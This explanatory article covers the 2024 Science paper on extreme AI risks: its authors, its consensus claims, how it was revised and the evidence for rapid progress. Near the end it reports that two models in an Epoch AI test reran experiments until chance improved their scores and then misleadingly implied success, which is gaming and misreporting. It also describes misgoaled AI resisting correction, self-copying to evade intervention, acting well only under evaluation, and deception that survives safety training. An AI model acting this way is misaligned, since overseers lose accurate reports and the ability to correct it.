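# "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress": the 2024 Science paper by Bengio, Hinton and 23 co-authors

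## What the paper is and the ideas it relies on

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* is an article in which the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, with 23 co-authors, warn of extreme risks from advanced artificial intelligence and propose research and government measures against them. The journal *Science* published it online on 20 May 2024 and in its 24 May issue (volume 384, pages 842 to 845). It appeared in Policy Forum, the journal's section for commentary on science and public policy.

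Bengio and colleagues argue that AI is advancing so quickly that systems that outperform people in many critical domains might arrive within this decade or the next. Companies are racing to build AI that can do most of the mental work people do and act without step-by-step human direction, and they have the money to make their training runs far larger. Developers do not yet know how to make sure that such a system pursues the goals they intend, and a capable system with the wrong goals could work to prevent people from correcting it. Competition would also push companies, governments and armies to hand decisions to AI and check them less. The possible harms range from large-scale cybercrime and manipulation to an irreversible loss of human control and, in the worst case, human extinction. To prepare, Bengio and colleagues want far more safety research, funded by at least a third of AI research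 budgets, and rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches set levels of ability.

They attach no probability to any of this, and they admit that they do not know how AI will develop. They still call for action now because, they argue, "the costs of being unprepared far outweigh those of premature preparation". A reader could accept every technical point and still resist this conclusion, because regulating a useful technology early has serious drawbacks too. The authors support their claim with little more than the scale of the possible harm and a comparison with climate change, which took decades to gain recognition. Their proposed rules would relax if progress slowed, though, which would limit the harm from a false alarm. The University of Oxford's press release of the same day, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, uses stronger wording. It describes "a very real chance"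 that unchecked progress will end in mass death or extinction, while the article says that it "could culminate" in them.

### What a Policy Forum is

A research report in *Science* presents new findings and describes the method and data, so other researchers can try to repeat the work. The journal's publisher, the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), lists "original peer-reviewed Research Articles" separately from news and editorial coverage. A Policy Forum discusses what existing results mean for policy. Ruhl, Posner and Ricketts, in *Engaging policy in science writing*, quote the publisher's instruction to authors: "Opinion is acceptable but other views should be acknowledged."

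Policy Forums vary widely. Ruhl and colleagues read all 220 published from 2011 to 2015 and checked each for a specific proposal, named institutions that could carry it out, and specific actions those institutions should take. Just under 27 percent had all three, and about 40 percent made no proposal. By these criteria, the Science paper belongs in the first group, because it proposes specific actions for regulators, companies and public funders. It reports no experiments or new data, so its factual claims depend on its references, of which there are 95 in the version the authors posted themselves.

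Outside review of the article was possible, perhaps likely, but the section heading alone does not establish whether it happened. Ruhl and colleagues write that Policy Forums are edited and "in many cases" reviewed by outside experts. A user of Academia Stack Exchange, answering the question *are comments considered publications*, quoted older guidance from the journal that commentary "may be peer-reviewed at the Editors' discretion". That is weak evidence for the rules of 2024, but it agrees with Ruhl and colleagues' account.

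The University of Oxford's repository and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem's research portal both label the article as peer reviewed. This suggests that referees saw the text before publication, but the label could also be just a category for anything that appears in a peer-reviewed journal, and neither catalogue gives any detail of a review. The Oxford record is also not fully reliable. It gives 9 September 2023 as the date of acceptance, which cannot be right for the text that *Science* published, because that text cites work from April 2024.

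Even a thorough peer review would establish less about this paper than about an experiment. Referees can check whether the paper describes the cited studies accurately and treats other opinions fairly, but they cannot confirm a forecast about systems that nobody has built. They also cannot verify that a third is the right share of a research budget, because that is a judgement about priorities.

### The terms

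Bengio and colleagues use *generalist* for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities in most cognitive work. In 2024, companies were still trying to build such systems. Narrow systems, such as programs that play chess or predict how proteins fold, had already overtaken people, but each at only one task. The term *general-purpose AI* sets a lower bar than *generalist*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence led by Bengio, uses it for software that learns patterns from large amounts of data and can perform a variety of tasks, which includes the models behind ChatGPT.

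An *autonomous* system is one that can "pursue goals and act in the world". Pursuing a goal here means choosing actions that tend to bring about some outcome, and doesn't imply consciousness. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" gives the example of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, which it classes as non-autonomous. Developers nevertheless quickly adapted GPT-4 to browse the web, design and run chemistry experiments, and operate other software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that developers adapt a model this way by surrounding it with additional code, called scaffolding, which gives it a memory, a browser and other tools so that it can plan, act, look at the result and plan again. Autonomy therefore depends partly on the software around a model, and a developer can add it after training. The Science paper described the systems of its day as having limited autonomy.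 The 2026 report found that by early that year autonomous systems, which it calls AI agents, were increasingly common across industries.

*Frontier* AI means the few most powerful systems at a given time, which the authors picture being built with billion-dollar supercomputers. They want these systems to face the strictest scrutiny and want governments to spare small, predictable models and low-risk academic research. A system at the frontier in 2024 may no longer be there two years later. Governments use the term a little more broadly. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), it also covers some narrow systems whose capabilities could cause comparable harm.

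The argument about wrong goals depends on *training by reward*. A modern AI model learns its behaviour from training instead of following rules that programmers write line by line. The model is a network of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection between them is a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. Developers first train the model on an enormous collection of text, images or other data, which gives it broad knowledge. They then refine it, often by reinforcement learning, in which each output receives positive or negative feedback and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make outputs like those that received positive feedback more likely. The feedback may come from people, or from an automatic check where a correct answer exists, as in mathematics or programming.

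In every case the reward stands in for what the developers want. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this can go wrong. The reward may not capture what the developers intended, so the system learns to satisfy the reward as specified rather than the intention behind it. Researchers call this reward misspecification. Even if the reward is sound, the training examples may leave out situations that the system later encounters, and in those situations it may turn out to have learned a different goal. This is called goal misgeneralisation.

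The authors most fear *loss of control*, a term with no agreed definition. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) surveyed the literature and found that existing definitions overlap but vary too much to yield a common one. They all describe a situation in which people can no longer effectively correct, restrain or shut down an AI system, but they differ on how bad and how permanent the situation has to be.

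- Bengio and colleagues write of losing control "irreversibly", so that human intervention no longer has any effect.
- The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the forerunner of the 2026 survey, requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".
- The 2026 edition requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible", which brings in disasters that people could reverse at a very high price.
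- The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for much less. As *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes it, the risk is that people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

A single unmanageable model inside one company could meet the European definition of loss of control and none of the others, so a claim that loss of control is near, or has already happened, means little unless the speaker says which definition they are using. Irreversible loss of control also does not have to mean extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the 2026 wording and notes that even a permanent loss would vary in severity, with the complete marginalisation of humanity as one possibility.

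The 2025 survey also separates "active" loss of control, in which AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, from a "passive" kind. Both appear in the Science paper. According to the paper, AI systems might copy themselves across computer networks to avoid human intervention, but they would not need such schemes if people simply gave them influence.

### The open letters of 2023

Several of the co-authors had signed public warnings in 2023. The first was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter of 22 March that called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. By early May it had more than 27,000 signatures. The co-authors who signed it included Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield.

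The second was the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that the non-profit released on 30 May 2023, as the broadcaster DW reported in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). It stated that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers kept it short to make severe concerns easier to voice and to show how many experts held them. But its brevity also meant that signatories did not have to agree on why AI might cause extinction or what anyone should do about it.

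The Science paper addresses that gap. Its first reference is to the *Statement on AI Risk*, in a sentence that also notes that researchers lack a consensus on how such risks arise and how to manage them. The paper's clearest addition is a causal account. The pause letter asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization" but didn't explain how that might happen. Bengio and colleagues describe how imperfect training could give a system unintended goals and how the system could then escape correction.

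The measures proposed in the Science paper are less new than they may look. The pause letter had already called for dedicated regulators, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic content, audits and certification, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. The Science paper repeats much of this, but it also puts the burden of proof on developers, who would have to argue with evidence that a system's risks stay within set limits. It ties the strictness of the rules to what AI can do and names a share of the research budget that should go to safety. It also replaces the call for an immediate pause with a call for governments to be ready to halt development if a system shows "worrying capabilities", which might happen soon or never.

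### The two summits

Each version of the paper came out shortly before an international meeting. The preprint appeared on 24 October 2023, according to a notice with the same title from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023). A week later, on 1 and 2 November, ministers and officials met at Bletchley Park in England for what the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes as the first summit of its kind.

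At the summit, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. They acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and listed "unintended issues of control" among the causes. They resolved to cooperate and encouraged developers to be transparent, but set no deadline or binding duty. The British government told Parliament that the summit's outcomes included a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI led by Bengio, a project that grew into the International AI Safety Report. Bengio also co-wrote the Science paper, so agreement between it and those reports is not fully independent.

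In October 2023, the authors were writing before governments had agreed on anything at the Bletchley summit. By May 2024 they had six months of promises to judge, and they said the first steps were important but fell "critically short" given how fast AI was advancing. They also complained that existing initiatives barely dealt with autonomous systems. The next occasion to press the point was the Seoul summit on 21 and 22 May, which Britain and South Korea hosted together to build on Bletchley, according to the UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024*. The Science paper came out the day before the summit opened. Philip Torr, an Oxford engineer and one of the co-authors, said in the press release that it was time "to go from vague proposals to concrete commitments".

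Some of the paper's concerns also appear in the texts of the AI Seoul Summit, which are in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). That publication also notes a set of voluntary safety commitments by AI companies. In a statement of 22 May, ministers recognised that severe risks could come from AI that evades human oversight, including through manipulation and deception or by replicating without permission. They also planned to identify thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, which is similar to the paper's proposal for rules that take effect at set levels of capability. The paper had been published only two days earlier and is unlikely to have shaped the statement's wording. The preprint, which had circulated for seven months, may have done so, but the Seoul texts mention neither version. Twenty-seven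 countries and the European Union signed the ministers' statement. China, which had joined the Bletchley Declaration, did not sign, although four of the paper's co-authors work at Chinese universities.

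## Who wrote it, what kind of consensus it was and how the text changed

The 25 people named on the Science paper are its authors and share responsibility for its claims, whereas signatories of an open letter endorse a text that someone else has usually finished. TIME magazine confused the two when it first presented the October 2023 preprint as an open letter. It then issued a correction stating that the preprint was a paper, but the corrected story still describes one of the co-authors as having "signed" it.

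Bengio is listed first, but the author list does not show who wrote which part. The last two are the corresponding authors, who answer questions about the text. They are Jan Brauner of the University of Oxford and Sören Mindermann of Oxford and Mila, the Montreal AI institute where Bengio also works.

### The 25 authors

| Country of main affiliation | Computer science | Other fields |
|---|---|---|
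| United States | Dawn Song, Pieter Abbeel, Trevor Darrell, Anca Dragan, Stuart Russell | Daniel Kahneman (psychology), Ashwin Acharya (AI policy) |
| Canada | Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Jeff Clune, Tegan Maharaj, Sheila McIlraith | Gillian Hadfield (law) |
| United Kingdom | Atılım Güneş Baydin, Philip Torr, David Krueger, Jan Brauner, Sören Mindermann | |
| China | Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang | Lan Xue, Qiqi Gao (both governance) |
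| Israel | Shai Shalev-Shwartz | Yuval Noah Harari (history) |
| Germany | Frank Hutter | |

Bengio, Hinton and Yao have each won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Russell co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Song is a leading researcher on computer security and privacy. In its press release, the University of Oxford calls all 25 "AI scientists", but the six people in the right-hand column are not. The other 19 are computer scientists, and most of them work on machine learning, the technology the paper is about.

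The authors' affiliations span six countries, but 14 of the 25 authors were affiliated with just three institutions. Five were at the University of California, Berkeley, and four at Oxford. Another five belonged to the Vector Institute in Toronto, according to its *World-leading AI Trust and Safety Experts Publish Major Paper* (2024). No author gave an affiliation in Africa, Latin America, India or Japan.

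Yao, Zhang and Xue work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Gao works at the East China University of Political Science and Law. Xue directs Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, Yao chairs its academic committee and Zhang sits on that committee, according to the university's introduction to a Chinese translation of the paper. Three of the four Chinese authors therefore have ties to the same institute. Their participation shows that prominent Chinese researchers were willing to endorse these proposals publicly, but it is weak evidence of what Chinese researchers in general believed.

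The translation is also milder than the English on important points. In the English, governments must be prepared to "license" the development of exceptionally capable systems, but the Chinese verb, *guanli*, means to manage or administer. The translator rendered "halt" as *zanting*, the ordinary word for suspending or pausing something, and omitted "should" from the statement that regulators "can and should" demand deep access to models for outside auditors. These may be slips, since most of the translation is faithful, but an official who read only the Chinese text would see a softer proposal than the one the four Chinese authors had endorsed.

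### Ties to industry and government

JanB, an account on the discussion forum LessWrong whose holder identifies as a co-author, wrote that one attraction of the project was that leading academics from the West and China had written the paper "with no participation from industry" (*All of JanB's Comments + Replies*). Jan Brauner is the only listed co-author whose name fits the account.

The remark is accurate if it refers to affiliations, because the 2023 preprint listed universities, research institutes and one think tank, but no companies. The declared interests show that several authors nevertheless had a stake in the industry or had advised it.

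- Shalev-Shwartz was chief technology officer of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems.
- Abbeel had co-founded the robotics company Covariant and was an investment partner at the venture capital firm AIX Ventures.
- Hadfield had been a senior policy adviser to OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and belonged to a technology advisory group at the research organisation RAND.
- Dragan had taken a post at Google DeepMind by the time the article appeared.
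- Krueger had been a research director for the British government's taskforce on foundation models in 2023, and in 2024 he joined the board of the Center for AI Policy, a non-profit.

Russell told TIME that the authors wanted to offer thinking "reasonably free of influence from vested interests". That qualified claim seems about right. Commercial ties would, if anything, give an author a reason to ask for weaker rules, and these authors asked for strict ones. But several of them do research on AI safety, and the paper calls for a large increase in its funding. Declarations of interest rarely cover this kind of incentive. It does not make the request wrong, but academics stand to gain from more research money.

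### Kahneman's authorship

Kahneman, a psychologist who had won the Nobel prize in economics, died on 27 March 2024 (Guala, *Daniel Kahneman (1934–2024)*, 2024), nearly eight weeks before *Science* published the article. Some readers asked how he could be an author of a text that others kept editing after his death. JanB replied that Kahneman "had approved the version of the manuscript after peer-review", that this version contained everything of substance, and that only the journal's editorial comments came later. SoerenMind, whose username matches the name Sören Mindermann, added that the authors had looked into academic norms and concluded that including him was probably the standard choice (*All of SoerenMind's Comments + Replies*).

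Guidance on the German site Wissenschaftliche Integrität broadly supports the decision. It advises researchers to consult an ombudsperson before leaving out someone who died during the publication process, and it recommends a note disclosing the death. The authors' own version of the Science paper carries such a note, a tribute to "our co-author", but it does not specify which draft he had approved. The authors were still working on at least the references after he died, as they give 1 May 2024 as the date they consulted the *Statement on AI Risk*.

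Library catalogues label the article as peer reviewed without giving details. JanB's comment in the exchange is much better evidence that referees saw it, because a corresponding author would know. SoerenMind also recalled, with an "if I remember right", that the other authors had no further round of approval for the final edits either. If so, the whole group agreed to a nearly finished manuscript, and fewer people approved the last changes of wording in *Science*.

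### What "consensus" meant

In the University of Oxford press release, Russell called the article "a consensus paper by leading experts". The Vector Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI also called it a consensus paper. The label came from the authors, who call it a "short consensus paper" in both the preprint and their own version of the Science paper.

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" represents a consensus only in the sense that its 25 authors agreed with it, as expected of any co-authored paper. Consensus statements in medicine usually follow a procedure in which organisers recruit a panel meant to represent a field, the members rate a series of statements, often anonymously and over several rounds, and the report records how many agreed. Bengio and colleagues describe no such procedure. Researchers who thought the danger far-fetched had little reason to join.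 Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, had publicly dismissed fears that AI would wipe out humanity, and he is not among the authors.

In the abstract of their own version, the authors call their work a consensus paper but also report that researchers have no consensus on how extreme risks arise or how to manage them. The two claims are compatible, since 25 people can agree on something that divides their field. The abstract in *Science* omits the phrase "consensus paper" and mentions only a lack of agreement "about how to manage them", so a reader of the journal could conclude that experts agree on the causes and disagree only about the remedies. The authors' longer wording is more accurate, because researchers disagreed about the causes too.

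The co-authors agreed on a list of measures, although their fears and forecasts differed. In the press release, Torr named totalitarian control of society as one of the biggest immediate risks. Harari warned of the end of the human species. Clune thought a breakthrough towards rapidly self-improving AI "could happen any month", and Hutter stressed that the world needed more AI research, provided it concentrated on safety. Abbeel, who had signed neither of the 2023 open letters, told TIME that he preferred the preprint's cautiously optimistic tone to the letters' alarmed tone.

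The paper's recommendations were not new. TIME reported that they reflected what policy researchers worried about extreme risks already agreed on, and that they resembled the most popular measures in a May 2023 survey of experts. That survey is probably *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* by Schuett and colleagues, which the Science paper cites. They invited 92 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society to rate 50 safety practices, and 51 of them replied. Of those who replied, 98% agreed at least somewhat that leading laboratories should assess risks before deployment and test models for dangerous capabilities. The agreement was nearly unanimous, but the organisers had picked the participants for their expertise in this subject.

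### Whether other AI researchers agreed

Opinion in surveys of the wider field is more mixed. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main American scientific society for the subject, published *Future of AI Research*, which included a survey with 475 respondents. About 70 percent opposed halting research towards artificial general intelligence until there is a way to fully control such systems. That halt is more sweeping than anything in the Science paper, which proposes that governments be ready to stop particular systems that show worrying capabilities, so a respondent could oppose the halt and still support the paper's proposal.

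Earlier in 2025, Field published *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI experts. Seventy-eight percent agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", but only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would have similar reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Most respondents therefore shared the concern without knowing a central argument for it. Bengio and colleagues rely on a version of this argument when they say that a system with the wrong goals might resist human intervention.

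The largest of these surveys is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Grace and colleagues. They questioned researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part in October 2023, the month of the preprint. Brauner was a co-author of this survey as well. Different groups of respondents received different questions about the worst outcomes:

- Asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", respondents gave a median of 5 percent.
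- Asked for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, another group gave a median of 10 percent.
- A third group answered the general question with a limit of 100 years, and their median was again 5 percent.

These figures can't all be correct probabilities, because extinction through loss of control of AI can't be more likely than extinction caused by AI in any way. Respondents apparently gave a higher number when the question specified how AI would cause extinction. The answers are therefore better evidence that researchers took the possibility seriously than of how likely it is. About 15 percent of those invited responded, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. But the same group's 2022 survey of 738 respondents found the same medians, so the publicity around the open letters did not produce them.

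Grace and colleagues also found that about 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, and that 70 percent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. Most of the field therefore agreed with Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors that safety research should get more priority, though the survey did not mention the paper's figure of a third of the budget. Many researchers also shared the belief that an extreme outcome is possible. The paper's account of how it would come about was not widely known, and none of these surveys covered the full set of government measures it proposed.

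### From the preprint to *Science*

The authors revised the preprint within weeks. In the November 2023 version, they added that safety standards should put "the onus on companies" to show that the dangers of their plans are acceptably small. When nobody knows whether a system is dangerous, this makes the uncertainty a reason to wait, whereas development would go on if regulators had to prove the danger.

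The November revision also changed a verb. The October version said governments should be prepared to "pause" development in response to worrying capabilities, and the revision changed this to "halt". "Pause" suggests a brief stop, while "halt" leaves the length open. In 2023, "pause" also recalled the open letter that had asked for six months without larger training runs. The revised sentence still limits the measure to the period "until adequate protections are ready", so the legal effect would be much the same.

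The move to *Science* changed far more. Trevor Darrell, a computer vision specialist at Berkeley, joined as the twenty-fifth author. The title gained the word "extreme", and the article concentrates on the gravest dangers. It omits the preprint's paragraph on harms already visible in 2023, such as misinformation and algorithmic discrimination. There the authors had insisted that dealing with present and future harms was "*not* a question of either/or". They may not have changed their minds, since space in the journal was short and their own version of the *Science* paper still cites an essay by Brauner and Alan Chan on this point. But the cut left the printed article more exposed to the complaint that talk of catastrophe distracts from people AI is already harming.

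The opening changed too. The preprint began by comparing GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that could not reliably count to ten, with AI four years later. The *Science* version instead gave annual growth rates for spending, the cost-effectiveness of chips and the efficiency of training methods. Growth rates, which other researchers can check, support a claim about where progress was heading, while the counting example showed only that it had been fast.

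The authors also cut a blunter sentence from the 2023 preprint, which said that if developers built advanced autonomous AI systems today, "we would not know how to make them safe". The article in *Science* instead explains how training can give a system goals that its developers never intended, and concedes that nobody knows "whether technical work can fundamentally solve these challenges in time". The change improves the argument, because a critic could have answered the old sentence by pointing to the safety training that companies already used, while the new passage identifies what such training might miss. The new version is also less reassuring than it looks, because the authors add that if safety remains too difficult, "extreme governance measures" would be necessary to keep competitors from cutting corners, a possibility that the preprint had not raised.

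New experiments probably explain some of the rewriting. In November 2023 the authors wrote that certain failures had appeared "only in theoretical models", but by May 2024 they had changed this to "only in theory or lab experiments". In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper agents*. They had deliberately trained language models to behave deceptively and found that the deception survived standard safety training. Brauner and Mindermann co-authored both papers, and the Science paper cites the result.

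The article in *Science* also calls for tests of *alignment*, which check whether a system is inclined to use a dangerous ability and not only whether it has one. The authors warn that an advanced system might behave well only because it is being evaluated. They also acknowledge more openly than before that tests of ability can sometimes show that a dangerous capability exists but cannot reliably rule one out. Because of this limit, it was no longer enough to let regulators examine a model before release, as the preprint had proposed. The authors therefore call for a safety case, in which the developer must argue from evidence that the risks are acceptable. The November 2023 version gave this "onus" only half a sentence, while the *Science* article makes it a central demand.

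The preprint had already called for standards that depend on what a model can do, but it left governments to decide when to act. The Science version added triggers that automatically bring in stricter rules if AI reaches certain capabilities. People who expect powerful AI in three years and people who expect it in thirty can therefore vote for the same law. The authors present this as a way to make policy "politically feasible despite disagreement and uncertainty". It may also have suited the authors themselves, who did not share a forecast.

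One change weakened the argument. In the preprint, companies, governments and armies "might be forced" to hand decisions to AI and cut back on human checks, because rivals who did so would otherwise outcompete them. In *Science*, they "may let" AI systems take over critical roles "in the name of efficiency". The preprint's wording explained why even an organisation that saw the danger might go along. Competition appears elsewhere in the article, but this passage now describes a choice that a sensible organisation could decline.

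### Where the authors stand now

Some of the paper's authors supported stronger measures before and after it appeared. Bengio and Russell had signed the March 2023 call for an immediate pause. In October 2025 they joined Hinton and Harari in signing the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing AI that far exceeds human abilities until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. The Science paper does not call for such a ban. It seems to propose what a pessimist like Russell and an optimist like Abbeel could both accept, so it is a poor guide to what its best-known authors would do on their own.

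In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published on 8 October 2026, Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier laboratories. This advice is in some tension with the Science paper's request that large technology companies spend far more of their research money on safety, because that research needs staff and much of it requires access to models that only the companies have. Abbeel, by contrast, has become more involved in the industry. He joined Amazon in 2024, and in December 2025 the company put him in charge of its research on frontier models.

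In 2024, Krueger and his co-authors asked governments to be ready to halt an AI system once it showed worrying capabilities. He now campaigns for a moratorium on the development of advanced AI, which would apply even without evidence of such capabilities.

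## The premise that AI would advance quickly

The Science paper's case for urgency rests on the premise that AI could advance quickly. Bengio and colleagues argue that people must take seriously the possibility that developers will build generalist AI systems that outperform humans in many critical domains "within the current decade or the next", which means before 2040. They give no probability for this, and they acknowledge that nobody knew how long it would take to develop the important capabilities that AI systems still lacked in 2024.

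This kind of claim is hard to refute. Even if no such system exists by 2040, the authors could still have been right in 2024 to call one a serious possibility. They would have been wrong if the money, hardware or ideas needed for further progress had been about to run out, so the best way to test the premise is to examine the inputs they list.

The threshold is also loosely defined. The authors never list the "critical domains", and the only examples elsewhere in the article are hacking, social manipulation and strategic planning. A system could beat most people at all three and still do ordinary office work badly. In the abstract of their own version, they add that "many experts" expect rapid, transformative progress. They cite no survey of forecasts, although Brauner had co-written a very large one.

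### The growth rates

The article gives three yearly rates. The authors leave them side by side, but multiplying them shows what they imply together.

| Input | Growth factor, one year | Growth factor, three years |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on training a leading model | 3 | 27 |
| Computation per dollar from AI chips | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Efficiency of training algorithms | 2.5 | 15.6 |
| All three multiplied | 10.5 | about 1,160 |

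A developer that spends three times as much as the year before, on chips that provide 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, gets 4.2 times the computation. An algorithm that is 2.5 times more efficient needs only 40 percent of the computation to reach the same result, so the developer can train as if it had 10.5 times as much computation as the year before. After three years at these rates, the largest training run would be equivalent to one using the original algorithms and about 1,160 times the original computation.

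The 1,160-fold figure measures what goes into training. The resulting model would not necessarily be 1,160 times as capable, because test scores usually rise far more slowly than computation does. The figure also depends on all three rates continuing, and small errors in them compound quickly. If algorithms improved by a factor of 1.5 a year instead of 2.5, the three-year figure would fall from 1,160 to 250.

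The algorithm rate is the most open to doubt. The paper applies it to "AI training algorithms" in general, but cites Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), a study of software that interprets images. The systems whose risks are discussed in the paper grew mainly out of language models, whose algorithms may have improved faster or slower. Without the algorithm rate, computation still increases 74-fold in three years, so the claim of rapid growth holds in a weaker form.

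### Whether companies could pay

Spending on AI training can keep tripling every year only if companies can afford it. Bengio and colleagues wrote that technology companies had the cash to make the latest training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger. In a footnote, they noted that at the end of 2022 Alphabet, Google's parent company, held $113.8 billion in cash and securities that it could sell quickly. They also cited an estimate that training GPT-4 cost $50 million and a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the whole process cost more than $100 million.

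Alphabet's cash reserve was large enough to fund a training run 100 to 1,000 times as expensive as GPT-4, though only barely at the upper end. A run 100 times as expensive would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, less than a tenth of the reserve. A run 1,000 times as expensive would cost $50 billion to $100 billion, or 44 to 88 percent of the reserve, and any board would hesitate to spend that much on one model. Alphabet was also unusually rich, and the footnote gives no other company's cash reserves. But companies can also borrow, sell shares and spend what they earn, so they can spend more than their reserves. If spending tripled every year, it would take a little over four years to reach 100 times the cost of GPT-4 and a little over six to reach 1,000 times. A lack of money alone was therefore unlikely to end the trend before the late 2020s.

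So far it has not. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, that new AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This is very fast, but slower than the 4.2-fold annual growth that the Science paper's rates imply for the largest training runs. Both rates could hold for a while, because a company can devote a growing share of its chips to a single run, but not indefinitely, since no run can use more chips than exist. The capacity figure doesn't test the paper's three rates individually, and those still rest on studies from 2022 and 2023.

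### What the models could do

In May 2024 a sceptic could have replied that spending was tripling while AI systems were hardly improving. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into a single score, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, set at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 126.2. GPT-4o, released a week before the Science paper and the best model then available, scored 128.8. The gain was less than three points in fourteen months, and the two scores' margins of error overlap widely.

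Progress sped up four months after the paper came out. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI finds that the best score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this ability. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart and colleagues. The gain since GPT-4o is therefore more than twice the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

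The arrival of reasoning models supports the authors' conclusion better than it supports their reasoning. They had mentioned that companies were developing new techniques, but their figures covered money, chips and efficiency, and nobody could have predicted reasoning models from those. The episode fits their warning about "sudden AI breakthroughs", which they made when arguing for flexible rules.

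### AI that speeds up AI research

Bengio and colleagues also wrote that progress in AI "enables faster AI progress", which might increase the growth rates themselves. The *Technical primer* of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes this as a feedback loop in which better AI does more of the research, which then produces still better AI. If the loop ran with no human intervention, researchers would call it recursive self-improvement.

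In 2024 the authors cited AI that helped with programming, data collection and chip design, but they did not estimate how much it sped up research. Clune made a stronger claim in the University of Oxford press release, saying that AI was "already dramatically speeding up AI development", but he gave no figure either. Much better evidence appeared in the autumn of 2026, though at first sight it is contradictory.

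*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 November, gives the premise more support. The company estimated how often its coding agents completed its researchers' tasks without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. The rates varied greatly by type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79 percent for watching training runs for problems and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

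OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated, so better models explain only an unknown part of the rise. Its staff still supplied most of the ideas. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that interviewees credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

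In a harder test, Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to carry out a whole research project (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each had to invent a way to improve a model after its initial training, with 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Epoch AI judged their methods against a technique that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

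GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the gain from the human technique, apparently by adapting older methods, and Claude Fable 5 achieved none. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, then misleadingly implied success in their write-ups. Two newer models that had probably seen the published technique in training still could not match it, so a shortage of ideas was not the only obstacle. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is "far from automating AI R&D", though they call recent progress exceptionally fast. The test covers only one technique, and results might differ on another.

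The two sets of results measure different things. OpenAI counted tasks that a researcher had already chosen and defined, while Epoch AI asked for the entire chain from idea to verified result. AI can do many of the steps well and still fail to complete the chain. Success at the steps is enough to support the Science paper's claim, which was only that AI makes research faster, not that it could replace researchers.

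The most direct evidence on speed comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks and that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. They tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI.

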